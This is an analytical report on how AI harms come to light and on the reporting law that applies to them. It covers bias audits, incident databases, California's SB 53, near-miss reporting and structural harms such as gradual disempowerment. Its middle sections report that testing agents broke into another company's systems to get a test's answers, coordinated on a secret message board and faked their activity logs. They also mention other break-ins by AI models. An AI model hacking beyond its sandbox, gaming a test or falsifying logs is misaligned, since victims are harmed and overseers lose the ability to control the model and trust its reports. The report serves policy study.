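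An honest explanation to an individual patient would not have revealed any of this. Suppose two patients each cost $5,000 last year and get the same score. One has three chronic illnesses and sees a doctor whenever she needs to. The other has five, but she lives far from a clinic and often goes without treatment. Each could receive a letter truthfully saying that her score was moderate because her past costs were moderate, and LIME or SHAP could correctly identify past costs as the main factor in both cases. To see the problem, the second patient would have to know how ill other people with her score were, and she would need that information about thousands of them to see that it was a racial disparity.

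The patient might have learned from a counterfactual explanation that she would have qualified if her care had cost more. That is odd enough to make a thoughtful person suspicious, and so is the general fact that the score predicts cost, which is the kind of information Vredenburgh would want institutions to give. But suspicion would not have shown whether the problem was real, how big it was or whom it affected.

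The case also shows a weakness in relying on outcome data. The score was about equally good at predicting costs for Black and White patients, so if the law had required its maker to publish predicted and actual costs for each group, those figures would not have revealed the bias. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with measures of health, such as signs of uncontrolled illness. A rule that requires outcome data therefore has to specify which outcome, and the one a company already tracks may be the wrong one.

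When the researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, it confirmed them in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The two then changed the score together to predict a combination of cost and health, which reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure. The manufacturer evidently had enough data to find the problem itself, but it seems nobody there had asked how ill the patients were.

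### Journalists with public records

Journalists often learn about AI failures from somebody else. The Philadelphia tip, for example, became national news after Anthropic disclosed it. But reporters sometimes find failures themselves. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county and checked whether prosecutors charged them with new crimes over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23% of White defendants.

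The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever a defendant's race. Both sides' figures were broadly correct. Mathematicians later showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot satisfy both standards of fairness. People could use the outcome data as evidence when arguing about whether COMPAS was fair, though the data did not settle the question.

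ProPublica could do this analysis because Florida has a strong public-records law, though the law was not written with AI in mind. ProPublica did not need to see how COMPAS worked. A reporter running the same analysis on Alice's bank would have no such law to rely on.

### New York City's compulsory audits

Lawmakers could require someone to check for harm, so that detection depends less on who happens to look. New York City tried this with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools for race and sex bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants that they use the tools.

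The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 30/40 = 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, though not as proof.

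In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required audit reports and notices to applicants. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have decided that its tool does not count. Outsiders cannot tell which, so the study does not show that more than 90% of the employers were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". They also found that nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, perhaps because the tools were fair, or perhaps because employers with worse results found a reason not to publish.

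The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly in response to complaints. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, found that the department had received only two complaints about these tools in about two years. Staff at the city's helpline misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

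Two complaints in a city of more than eight million people are weak evidence that employers gave the required notices. The law relied on applicants to report missing notices, but an applicant who never receives one may not know that the employer used an automated tool, and so may have no reason to complain.

Even with better enforcement, Local Law 144 would leave some harms undetected because it does not require auditors to test for disability bias, the kind that Kyle Behm's father complained about. An impact ratio compares how often a tool selects people from each group but does not measure whether those people are suited to the job, so a tool that chose applicants at random would score close to 1.

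The city could solve the problem of null compliance fairly cheaply by requiring every large employer to state publicly either that it uses a covered tool, with a link to the audit, or that it does not. Anyone could then spot an employer that broke the rule by posting no statement, and inspectors would have a specific claim to investigate if a statement was false.

### Incident databases

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures in public databases so that developers and governments can learn from them. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which was started by volunteers and went public in 2020. Anyone can submit a report and editors decide what to include, but most of the material comes from news articles. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically scans the news for incidents.

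One of the monitor's entries, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July. It has an AI-generated summary and gives a reason for classifying the event as an incident. The entry, dated 1 September, describes three affected organisations. Anthropic disclosed the fourth break-in on 9 September. The monitor could not have included it earlier, because its entries are based on published news reports, and the journalists were relying on Anthropic.

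Databases like these make known failures easier to find and compare, but they do little to uncover new ones. To appear in one, a harm has to pass the filters that Mengesha and colleagues describe and interest an editor. If an applicant is wrongly rejected and nobody knows the rejection was wrong, the case will be missing. The databases will also miss failures that a company finds in its logs and quietly fixes, and complaints that it settles in private. Bad advice that costs each of a million people ten dollars is unlikely to make the news, and so are harms spread across many institutions, at least until a researcher measures them. The databases will also undercount incidents in places with few reporters.

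The number of entries in an AI incident database is a poor measure of how much harm AI does. A biased health score that affects millions of patients may count as one incident, and so may a single false tip that no detective read. If the count doubles in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, companies may have disclosed more, or editors may have become more interested. A good disclosure law would probably raise a country's count even if AI did no more harm than before.

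Databases would be more useful if they recorded how each failure came to light. Wu recommends that every report on an AI agent's failure include how long it went unnoticed and who noticed it. With enough such entries, researchers could directly compare complaints, logs, outside tests and audits, and lawmakers could see which deserve more money. This information is often easy to record. The entry for the Philadelphia tip, for example, would show that the developer noticed it after 72 days.

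## Reporting laws that depend on visible harm

Incident databases can collect only failures that someone has already disclosed. A government can order companies to report their own failures, but it must decide which failures count. California's law mainly covers failures that have already killed or injured someone. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and a state official later said that the law had not required OpenAI to report the break-in.

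### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI policy, the law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Even if Alice's bank misjudged many applicants, the law would not cover it unless it had trained such a model itself.

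A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A smaller frontier developer only has to publish basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details. The law follows the "trust but verify" approach of the California report. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

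Most of these duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
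- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Frontier developers of any size must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

1. **Compromised weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
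2. **Catastrophe.** A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. **Loss of control.** Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. **Deception.** A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

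A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Read literally, even the 24-hour deadline may come too late, because it applies only once something is already a critical safety incident. If a developer lost control of a model that was about to hurt people but had not yet hurt anyone, the deadline would apply only if the model's behaviour also met the definition of deception.

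Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential portal where members of the public can also submit reports. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary each year.

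### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, announced that the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week and responded to it. An autonomous AI system had run the attack from start to finish, and Hugging Face had used AI of its own to detect and analyse it. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials.

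Hugging Face had found the trace, recognised it as an attack and worked out that AI was behind it. The public learned that the agents were OpenAI's when the company disclosed it on 21 July. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, and the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had shut down the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

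OpenAI then let outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a secret message board, about 700 had joined the attack, and agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days in June and July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

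On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That answer is less satisfying here than it would be if a criminal had stolen an AI company's customer list. The company's own models did the hacking, and the opening section of SB 53 lists AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers that prompted the law.

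OpenAI did not hide the attack, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. But OpenAI decided for itself what to disclose and what the investigators could see. Nobody knows how many similar incidents other developers have not disclosed.

### Whether the attack met any of the four definitions

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026), who write for the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, examine whether the law required the attack to be reported. They rule out the first three kinds of incident because each requires a kind of harm that did not occur. The attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if somebody gets hurt, even when the case seems as clear as agents breaking into another company against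 their developer's wishes.

That leaves deception, which has three parts. One is that the model must have deceived its developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable because the agents had tried to pass a test with stolen answers, though the agents might simply have used every means available. Nobody had yet said publicly whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The finding about the faked logs, which came out in late August after Snow spoke at the hearing, makes deception much easier to argue.

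The behaviour must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The law's wording excludes only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's was designed to elicit hacking on a set task, though KQED reports that the law excludes this kind of test. Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably meets this requirement too.

They most doubt that the incident met the requirement to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Better hacking skills make a catastrophe more likely, but so do most improvements in AI, and an attack that cost one company some money is far less serious than one that kills more than 50 people. Someone could reply that hundreds of agents had just carried out a cyberattack with no human oversight, which is exactly the sort of conduct the definition describes. Still, a company's lawyer could honestly conclude that the company had no duty to report.

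Arnold and Llerena's broader complaint is that the law gets the order wrong. Before a developer knows whether a report is due, it has to decide whether the model was being deceptive or whether the incident points to greater danger. Often nobody can tell until someone has investigated, and the report is supposed to start that investigation. If the developer decides that no report is due, the state may never learn of the incident and so be unable to question the decision.

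The state might not have learned much from a report anyway. A report has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. Arnold and Llerena list what an official would want to know, such as how long the attack went unnoticed, whether there had been earlier warning signs, how quickly OpenAI told Hugging Face, and what OpenAI would change before resuming testing. The law does not require a developer to disclose any of this unprompted.

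New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would not have filled the gap. According to Arnold and Llerena, both also require developers to report critical safety incidents and define the term as California does. This lets companies make one decision for all three states, but an incident outside California's definition is also outside the other two, so the extra laws add little chance of detection.

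### How the law came to require injuries

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to report a broader set of incidents, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists in its July 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*. According to the committee's September analysis, the bill's supporters narrowed it to address opponents' concerns, partly by limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

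| | Draft of July 2025 | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Compromised weights | Reportable even if nobody is hurt | Reportable only after death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable after death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Reportable only after death or bodily injury |
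| Deception of the developer | Reportable unless a test was designed to elicit it | Also has to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

The July draft would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The faked logs could have counted as deception without any argument about catastrophic risk. The costs to Hugging Face might have been enough for the attack to count as loss of control.

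The changes made over those two months left developers with fewer incidents to report, even though one of them halved the number of deaths needed to meet the definition of catastrophe. The other changes had a larger effect on reporting than the lower death threshold.

The injury requirement has advantages, since a death is easy to verify and a company can tell its engineers in one sentence what to look for. But deaths are also the harms the public is most likely to hear about anyway. Arnold and Llerena argue that if companies report only mass casualties or enormous losses, the government will learn little it did not already know. This is slightly overstated, because a report could still reveal that AI had contributed to a disaster that looked like an ordinary crime or accident, though too late to prevent it.

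### What California has proposed since

OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, an earlier and tougher bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Since the attack, they have publicly called for strengthening SB 53, Mission Local reports. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot".

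Two days after the state sued, Newsom's office published recommendations for new legislation. The recommendations, summarised in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would require companies to report more kinds of incident and have their models independently tested throughout development. The state would set minimum safety standards and could order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. SB 1047 would likewise have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down.

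On 7 December Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would put much of this into law. Most of the headlines were about its threshold for catastrophic risk. La (2026) reports in *Is one death from AI too many?* that the bill would set it at a single death or serious injury. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) adds that Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, supports lowering the threshold.

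Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) would require companies to report loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026. They would have 24 hours instead of 15 days, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The state would assign evaluators to work inside the largest developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could order a company to disclose information about an incident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a commentary that strongly endorses the bill, notes that it would also lower the threshold at which the law covers a model to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the current figure.

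The legislature can take up the bill in January, but Congress may intervene. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft federal bill, not yet introduced, that would override for three years state laws on the development of AI models.

### The argument for reporting near misses

For Hugging Face, the attack was a real harm. Measured against the deaths and injuries that SB 53 is concerned with, it was a near miss. The argument that companies should have to report such events has four premises:

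1. The faults that cause disasters usually cause less serious events first.
2. Someone outside the company could learn enough from those events to help prevent a disaster.
3. Companies will not report enough of them voluntarily.
4. The benefit will exceed the cost of making, reading and acting on the reports.

A simple model shows how much evidence a law can miss by waiting for injuries. Suppose a fault keeps recurring, and each time there is an independent chance q that it injures someone. The average number of harmless occurrences before the first injury is

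(1 − q) / q

If q, the chance that an occurrence injures someone, is 1 in 100, then on average 99 harmless occurrences will come before the first injury. A law that counts only injuries would not require the company to report them. A law that covered near misses would give officials a 99% chance of at least one warning before anyone gets hurt, provided that the company noticed and reported the events.

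Real faults are less regular than this. The next version of a model may be more capable, so q may rise and the harmless occurrences may make the risk look smaller than it is. Some disasters may also have no milder form. For example, someone who uses a model to help make a biological weapon may succeed at the first serious attempt. The first premise is therefore more plausible for agents exceeding their instructions, which companies have now seen many times, than for deliberate misuse.

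The third premise also has some support. To their credit, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed break-ins by their own models when SB 53 did not clearly require it. But Mission Local reports that Reuters has since linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which nobody had previously disclosed. Arnold and Llerena add that as long as reporting is voluntary, the companies that disclose the most will attract the most scrutiny. California's lawsuit may reinforce that lesson, whatever its merits, because the state is suing over an attack that OpenAI had disclosed.

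### Too many reports, or too little looking

Opponents can reply that the agency would receive more reports than it could handle. An AI company's records contain a huge number of odd events. Anthropic's first scan of its transcripts flagged millions of them, but only four incidents proved serious. If the law had required a report for everything flagged, those four would have been very hard to find. The false tip to the Philadelphia police shows how an important message can be overlooked in a busy inbox.

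How serious this problem is depends on how the law defines a near miss. La reports that AI companies disclosed dozens of loss-of-control incidents in recent months. An office with a few specialists could read that many reports, or even several hundred. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies report urgent incidents at once in a brief notice and the rest in periodic reports. They would also let officials drop a type of event from the list once everyone understood it.

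The effect on companies is more worrying. Under SB 53, the 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that does not look for incidents has none to report. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only because staff were preparing files for METR. A company that expected a report to bring bad publicity or a lawsuit might decide not to search old transcripts. Requiring companies to report near misses too would increase this temptation, because near misses are more common and easier to overlook.

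Arnold and Llerena would require a minimum standard of risk assessment, so that a company could not avoid reporting by skipping the work that would reveal a problem. They would also let companies submit some information anonymously or as combined figures. The evaluators that AB 1 would place inside large developers might also help, since the state would assign them and they would have less reason to ignore problems.

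### What aviation does

US aviation has dealt with both problems for decades. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after a misunderstanding about how low it could safely descend, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

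The government responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics use it to report close calls, including their own mistakes. NASA removes their names before it shares the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates the industry, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and its analysts screen them for urgent hazards, so such a system can work even with a large volume of reports.

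The comparison has limits. NASA's reports come mostly from individuals who want to keep their licences, and radar or a colleague may well have recorded the mistake already. An AI company may be the only one that knows about an incident, and a promise not to fine it would not protect it from customers' reactions or a victim's lawsuit. The company may therefore be better off staying silent, even with a promise of leniency.

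SB 53 protects employees from retaliation only if their work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents and they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger". An engineer who saw a worrying but harmless escape might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law could still apply. A confidential reporting channel for such engineers would resemble NASA's system more closely than a corporate filing does.

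NASA's system is also voluntary, so its success does not show that compulsory reporting of near misses would work. A separate US rule is more relevant to SB 53. It requires aircraft operators to immediately notify federal crash investigators of certain events, such as an in-flight fire or a flight control malfunction, even if everyone lands safely. Similarly, California's data-breach law may require a hacked company to notify people whose data was stolen, even if no one has misused the data yet.

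A list like this could work for AI. It might include a model gaining unauthorised access to someone else's computers, a model falsifying its own logs, and the theft of a model's weights. Engineers could usually tell whether one of these events had happened without estimating the risk of a catastrophe. The list would have covered the attack on Hugging Face and the four break-ins that Anthropic found. It would not have covered the tip to the Philadelphia police, because it was sent through a form that anyone could use. Anthropic could still have included the tip in a periodic report.

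No legislature will get such a list right the first time. Newsom's office has defended SB 53 as designed for updating, but its required annual review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which failed in July. Months before the attack, Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that any federal version should let an agency change which incidents companies must report. Congress can take years to amend a law, even when most people agree that it should.

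### From fifty deaths to one

Lowering the threshold from fifty deaths to one would not by itself have made the attack on Hugging Face count as a catastrophe, because nobody died or was seriously injured. The change also would not affect the rules on compromised weights and loss of control, which already apply after a single injury.

The lower number would still make more incidents reportable. If a model helped someone make a chemical weapon that killed one person, the developer would have to report it. Deception would also become easier to establish, because the developer would have to ask whether the incident had made one death or serious injury materially more likely, rather than more than fifty. A swarm of agents that can break into a technology company might also be able to disrupt a hospital, so the attack on Hugging Face might well qualify. But the developer would still be making a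 contestable judgement about risk before the state had the facts.

Developers' published frameworks have to address every catastrophic risk as the law defines it. If that definition included every foreseeable way a model might contribute to one serious injury through the listed kinds of conduct, the frameworks could become longer and less focused on the worst dangers. A legislature could avoid this by keeping a high threshold for the frameworks and a much lower one for incident reports, which take less work to write.

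A reporting rule based on deaths, however few, still waits until someone is hurt. It would also leave out harms like the biased health score, which built up over many decisions and had no single incident to report. AB 1 comes closest to fixing the problem for runaway agents in the provision that adds last summer's loss-of-control incidents, which has attracted less attention than the death count. The legislature could give up this provision in negotiation, as it gave up the broader triggers in 2025. If only the lower death threshold remained, a developer whose agents broke into another company without hurting anyone could still argue that it had nothing to report.

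## The argument that safety overlooks structural harm

Structural harm often does not arise from a specific incident, so even a perfect incident-reporting law would often miss it. Critics argue that AI safety, as governments and companies now practise it, is poorly suited to addressing such harm.

### What makes a harm structural

In *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (1969), the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung described "structural violence" as avoidable harm that nobody in particular inflicts. One of his examples was tuberculosis. A death from it in the eighteenth century was probably unavoidable, but doctors now know how to treat it, so Galtung would look for the cause of a death today in how societies distribute medicine and money.

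The philosopher Iris Marion Young, in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), explained how this can happen among people who break no rules. She imagined Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. Sandy cannot afford anything near her job, and when she finds a flat further out, the landlord wants three months' rent in advance. Everyone she deals with behaves legally, and some are kind to her, but together they leave her facing homelessness. Young calls it structural injustice when social processes put a group under such a threat while giving others more opportunities.

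Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) brought this way of thinking to AI policy. Analysts usually sorted AI's risks into accidents, in which a system does something unintended, and misuse, in which a person uses a system to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structure, meaning the incentives and surroundings that technology creates. Europe's railways, for example, worked as intended and nobody misused them, but some historians think their interlocking timetables helped to cause the First World War by forcing governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all.

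They also suggest a test, which is whether changing one person's behaviour could greatly reduce the chance of harm. In an accident or a case of misuse it could, but in a structural case the risk would stay much the same. After an avalanche, for example, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than to ask who set it off.

Together, these accounts define a harm as structural if it is avoidable, results from how several parties' actions combine, and would mostly remain even if each party met the ordinary standards for its own conduct.

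Harm can be hidden or widespread without being structural. If a software fault makes Alice's bank misread her income, nobody may notice for years, but the bank can end the harm by fixing the fault. If a chatbot gives a million people the same wrong tax advice, one company caused the problem and can correct it. The harm from the health-care score that underrated Black patients' needs was both hidden and widespread, yet the score's maker could remove much of the bias by changing what the score predicted. The unequal access to care behind the misleading cost data was structural, and a better score did not change it. Structural harm can also be visible, as unemployment often is.

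Highly visible harms can also have structural causes. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The car had detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its rivals. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* therefore recommends looking for structural causes in any risk instead of treating structural risk as a separate category. Its author later doubted that the term "structural risk" was very useful, because failures often combine malice, incompetence and bad incentives.

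### The argument in four steps

The complaint about AI safety runs as follows:

1. Safety institutions act on harm that people can see, date and attribute to someone.
2. Structural harm usually lacks at least one of these marks.
3. Safety institutions therefore leave most structural harm unaddressed.
4. Structural harm from AI is serious, or could become so.

If this is right, a safety regime could work exactly as designed and still miss some of the worst things AI does.

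SB 53 is good evidence for the first step, since its definition of catastrophic risk covers only mass casualties or enormous losses from a single incident. But the first step describes a habit that safety institutions can change. Nobody can trace an individual death to a particular vehicle's exhaust, yet governments limit vehicle emissions, partly because researchers compared death rates in cities with cleaner and dirtier air. A safety agency can act on harm that nobody can date or attribute case by case, if somebody has measured it. The argument is more convincing as a criticism of what people working on AI safety choose to measure than as a claim about what they can address.

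### Failures that weaken the means of correction

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) support the second step in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. They argue that the most neglected AI failures are hard to see because they look like ordinary work, hard to date because they build up slowly, and hard to attribute because they involve many models, tools and people. These failures also "degrade correction", meaning they weaken the people and procedures that would have caught the error.

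Suppose a loan officer at Alice's bank reviews every refusal that the model recommends. The model is usually right, so after a year the officer approves most refusals without reading the file. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they have reason to. The bank can still tell a regulator that a person reviews every case, an arrangement that Kasneci and Kasneci call "fictional human oversight".

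The effect on detection could be large. In the chain of detection, halving the chance that somebody recognises a problem halves the share of harms detected, if the other steps work as well as before. The officer will also miss mistakes unrelated to AI, such as a colleague's typing error.

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* is a perspective piece, and Kasneci and Kasneci say they have not measured how common the failures it describes are. Many of their examples are hidden but not structural. In prompt injection, for instance, an attacker plants instructions in a document that an AI system will read, and the company that runs the system is responsible for defending it.

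Their account of the information environment comes closer to describing structural harm. AI systems learn from text on the internet, and a growing share of that text comes from other AI systems. If developers do not add enough new human writing, rare cases can gradually disappear from what the models learn, including those that matter most for catching errors. Each website that publishes AI-written text contributes very little to the problem, which can arise even if none of them publishes anything false.

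### Gradual disempowerment

The most ambitious case for the fourth step, that structural harm is serious, comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. Their argument has six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly serve human interests, but nothing guarantees that they will.
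2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work.
3. If AI does the work instead, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those outcomes more effectively.
5. These systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one can spread to the others.
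6. If the losses go far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or shape events, and may even struggle to survive.

The second claim is the least familiar. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of it. Firms mostly make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. Governments likewise need citizens to pay taxes and serve in the army. States that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less, and Kulveit and colleagues think these states show what can happen when that need weakens.

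This process can continue through ordinary decisions. Firms replace staff with AI because their competitors are doing so, and governments automate their administration because it is cheaper and works better. The economy may grow quickly throughout, so anyone watching only the usual economic figures would miss the change. If a government responded by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, people could still buy things, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) also includes harmful feedback loops of this general kind among the structural risks of AI.

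Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only the feedback that makes things worse. In their account, a society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies argue, organise and resist. Jedlička also suggests that the expectation of very powerful AI could alone cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives.

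Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that firms would use their growing economic power to influence politics and public opinion, and that AI surveillance could let a state stop protests before they had any effect. Still, Jedlička's objection makes it much less likely that the process would continue to its end undisturbed. The process could still do harm, because people can only resist a change they have noticed. How much protection resistance offers therefore depends partly on whether anyone is measuring the loss of influence.

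### Ten employers and one screening system

A smaller example shows why openness about decisions may fail to reveal a structural harm. Ten employers each screen job applicants with software that wrongly rejects 30% of good applicants, and every good applicant applies to all ten.

If the ten systems make their mistakes independently, the chance that all of them reject the same good applicant is

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

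or about 6 in a million. If all ten employers use the same system with the same settings, a person whom one employer rejects will be rejected by the rest, so the chance is 30%.

| | Ten independent systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants each employer wrongly rejects | 30% | 30% |
| Average wrongful rejections per good applicant | 3 | 3 |
| Good applicants whom all ten accept | 2.8% | 70% |
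| Good applicants whom all ten reject | 0.0006% | 30% |

Among a million good applicants, independent systems and a shared system both produce three million wrongful rejections. Independent systems spread these across the applicants, so nearly everyone is accepted somewhere, while the shared system rejects the same 300,000 people everywhere.

Each employer could publish its error rate, explain every rejection accurately and pass an honest audit, and none of this would distinguish the two cases. The explanations might not help applicants either, since ten truthful letters giving the same reason would look like good evidence that an applicant was unsuitable.

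If one employer switched to an independent system with the same error rate, the share of good applicants whom all ten reject would fall from 30% to 9%. The example is milder than an avalanche because one party's choice can make a large difference. But that employer would still reject 30% of good applicants, so it would see no reason to switch from its own figures.

Something like this happened to Kyle Behm, the applicant whose personality test gave him a "red" score. According to Hedden and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), he eventually learned that all the firms that had rejected him used the same hiring algorithm.

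### What hiring records and tests show

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that monoculture makes outcomes more uniform, so that some people succeed everywhere and others nowhere. The paper also noted that human managers who share the same prejudices could produce this pattern without software.

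In their study of the vendor pymetrics, Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied for four positions failed the screening for all four. If each position had independently rejected people at the vendor's average rate of about 42%, the figure would have been about 3%. In the researchers' simulations, applicants needed 25 applications to reduce their chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

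Some of those people may have been unsuitable, and the researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were. They compared their results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the economists had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, so there were no bad applicants for every company to reject.

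The pymetrics records also show how combining data can hide a problem. Across all positions, the vendor's models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, above the 0.8 warning level. But when the researchers looked at each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin in about 11% of positions, which received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. New York City's guidance on Local Law 144 appears to let an auditor merge data from several employers, so a vendor could pass the city's audit while some of its clients had a problem.

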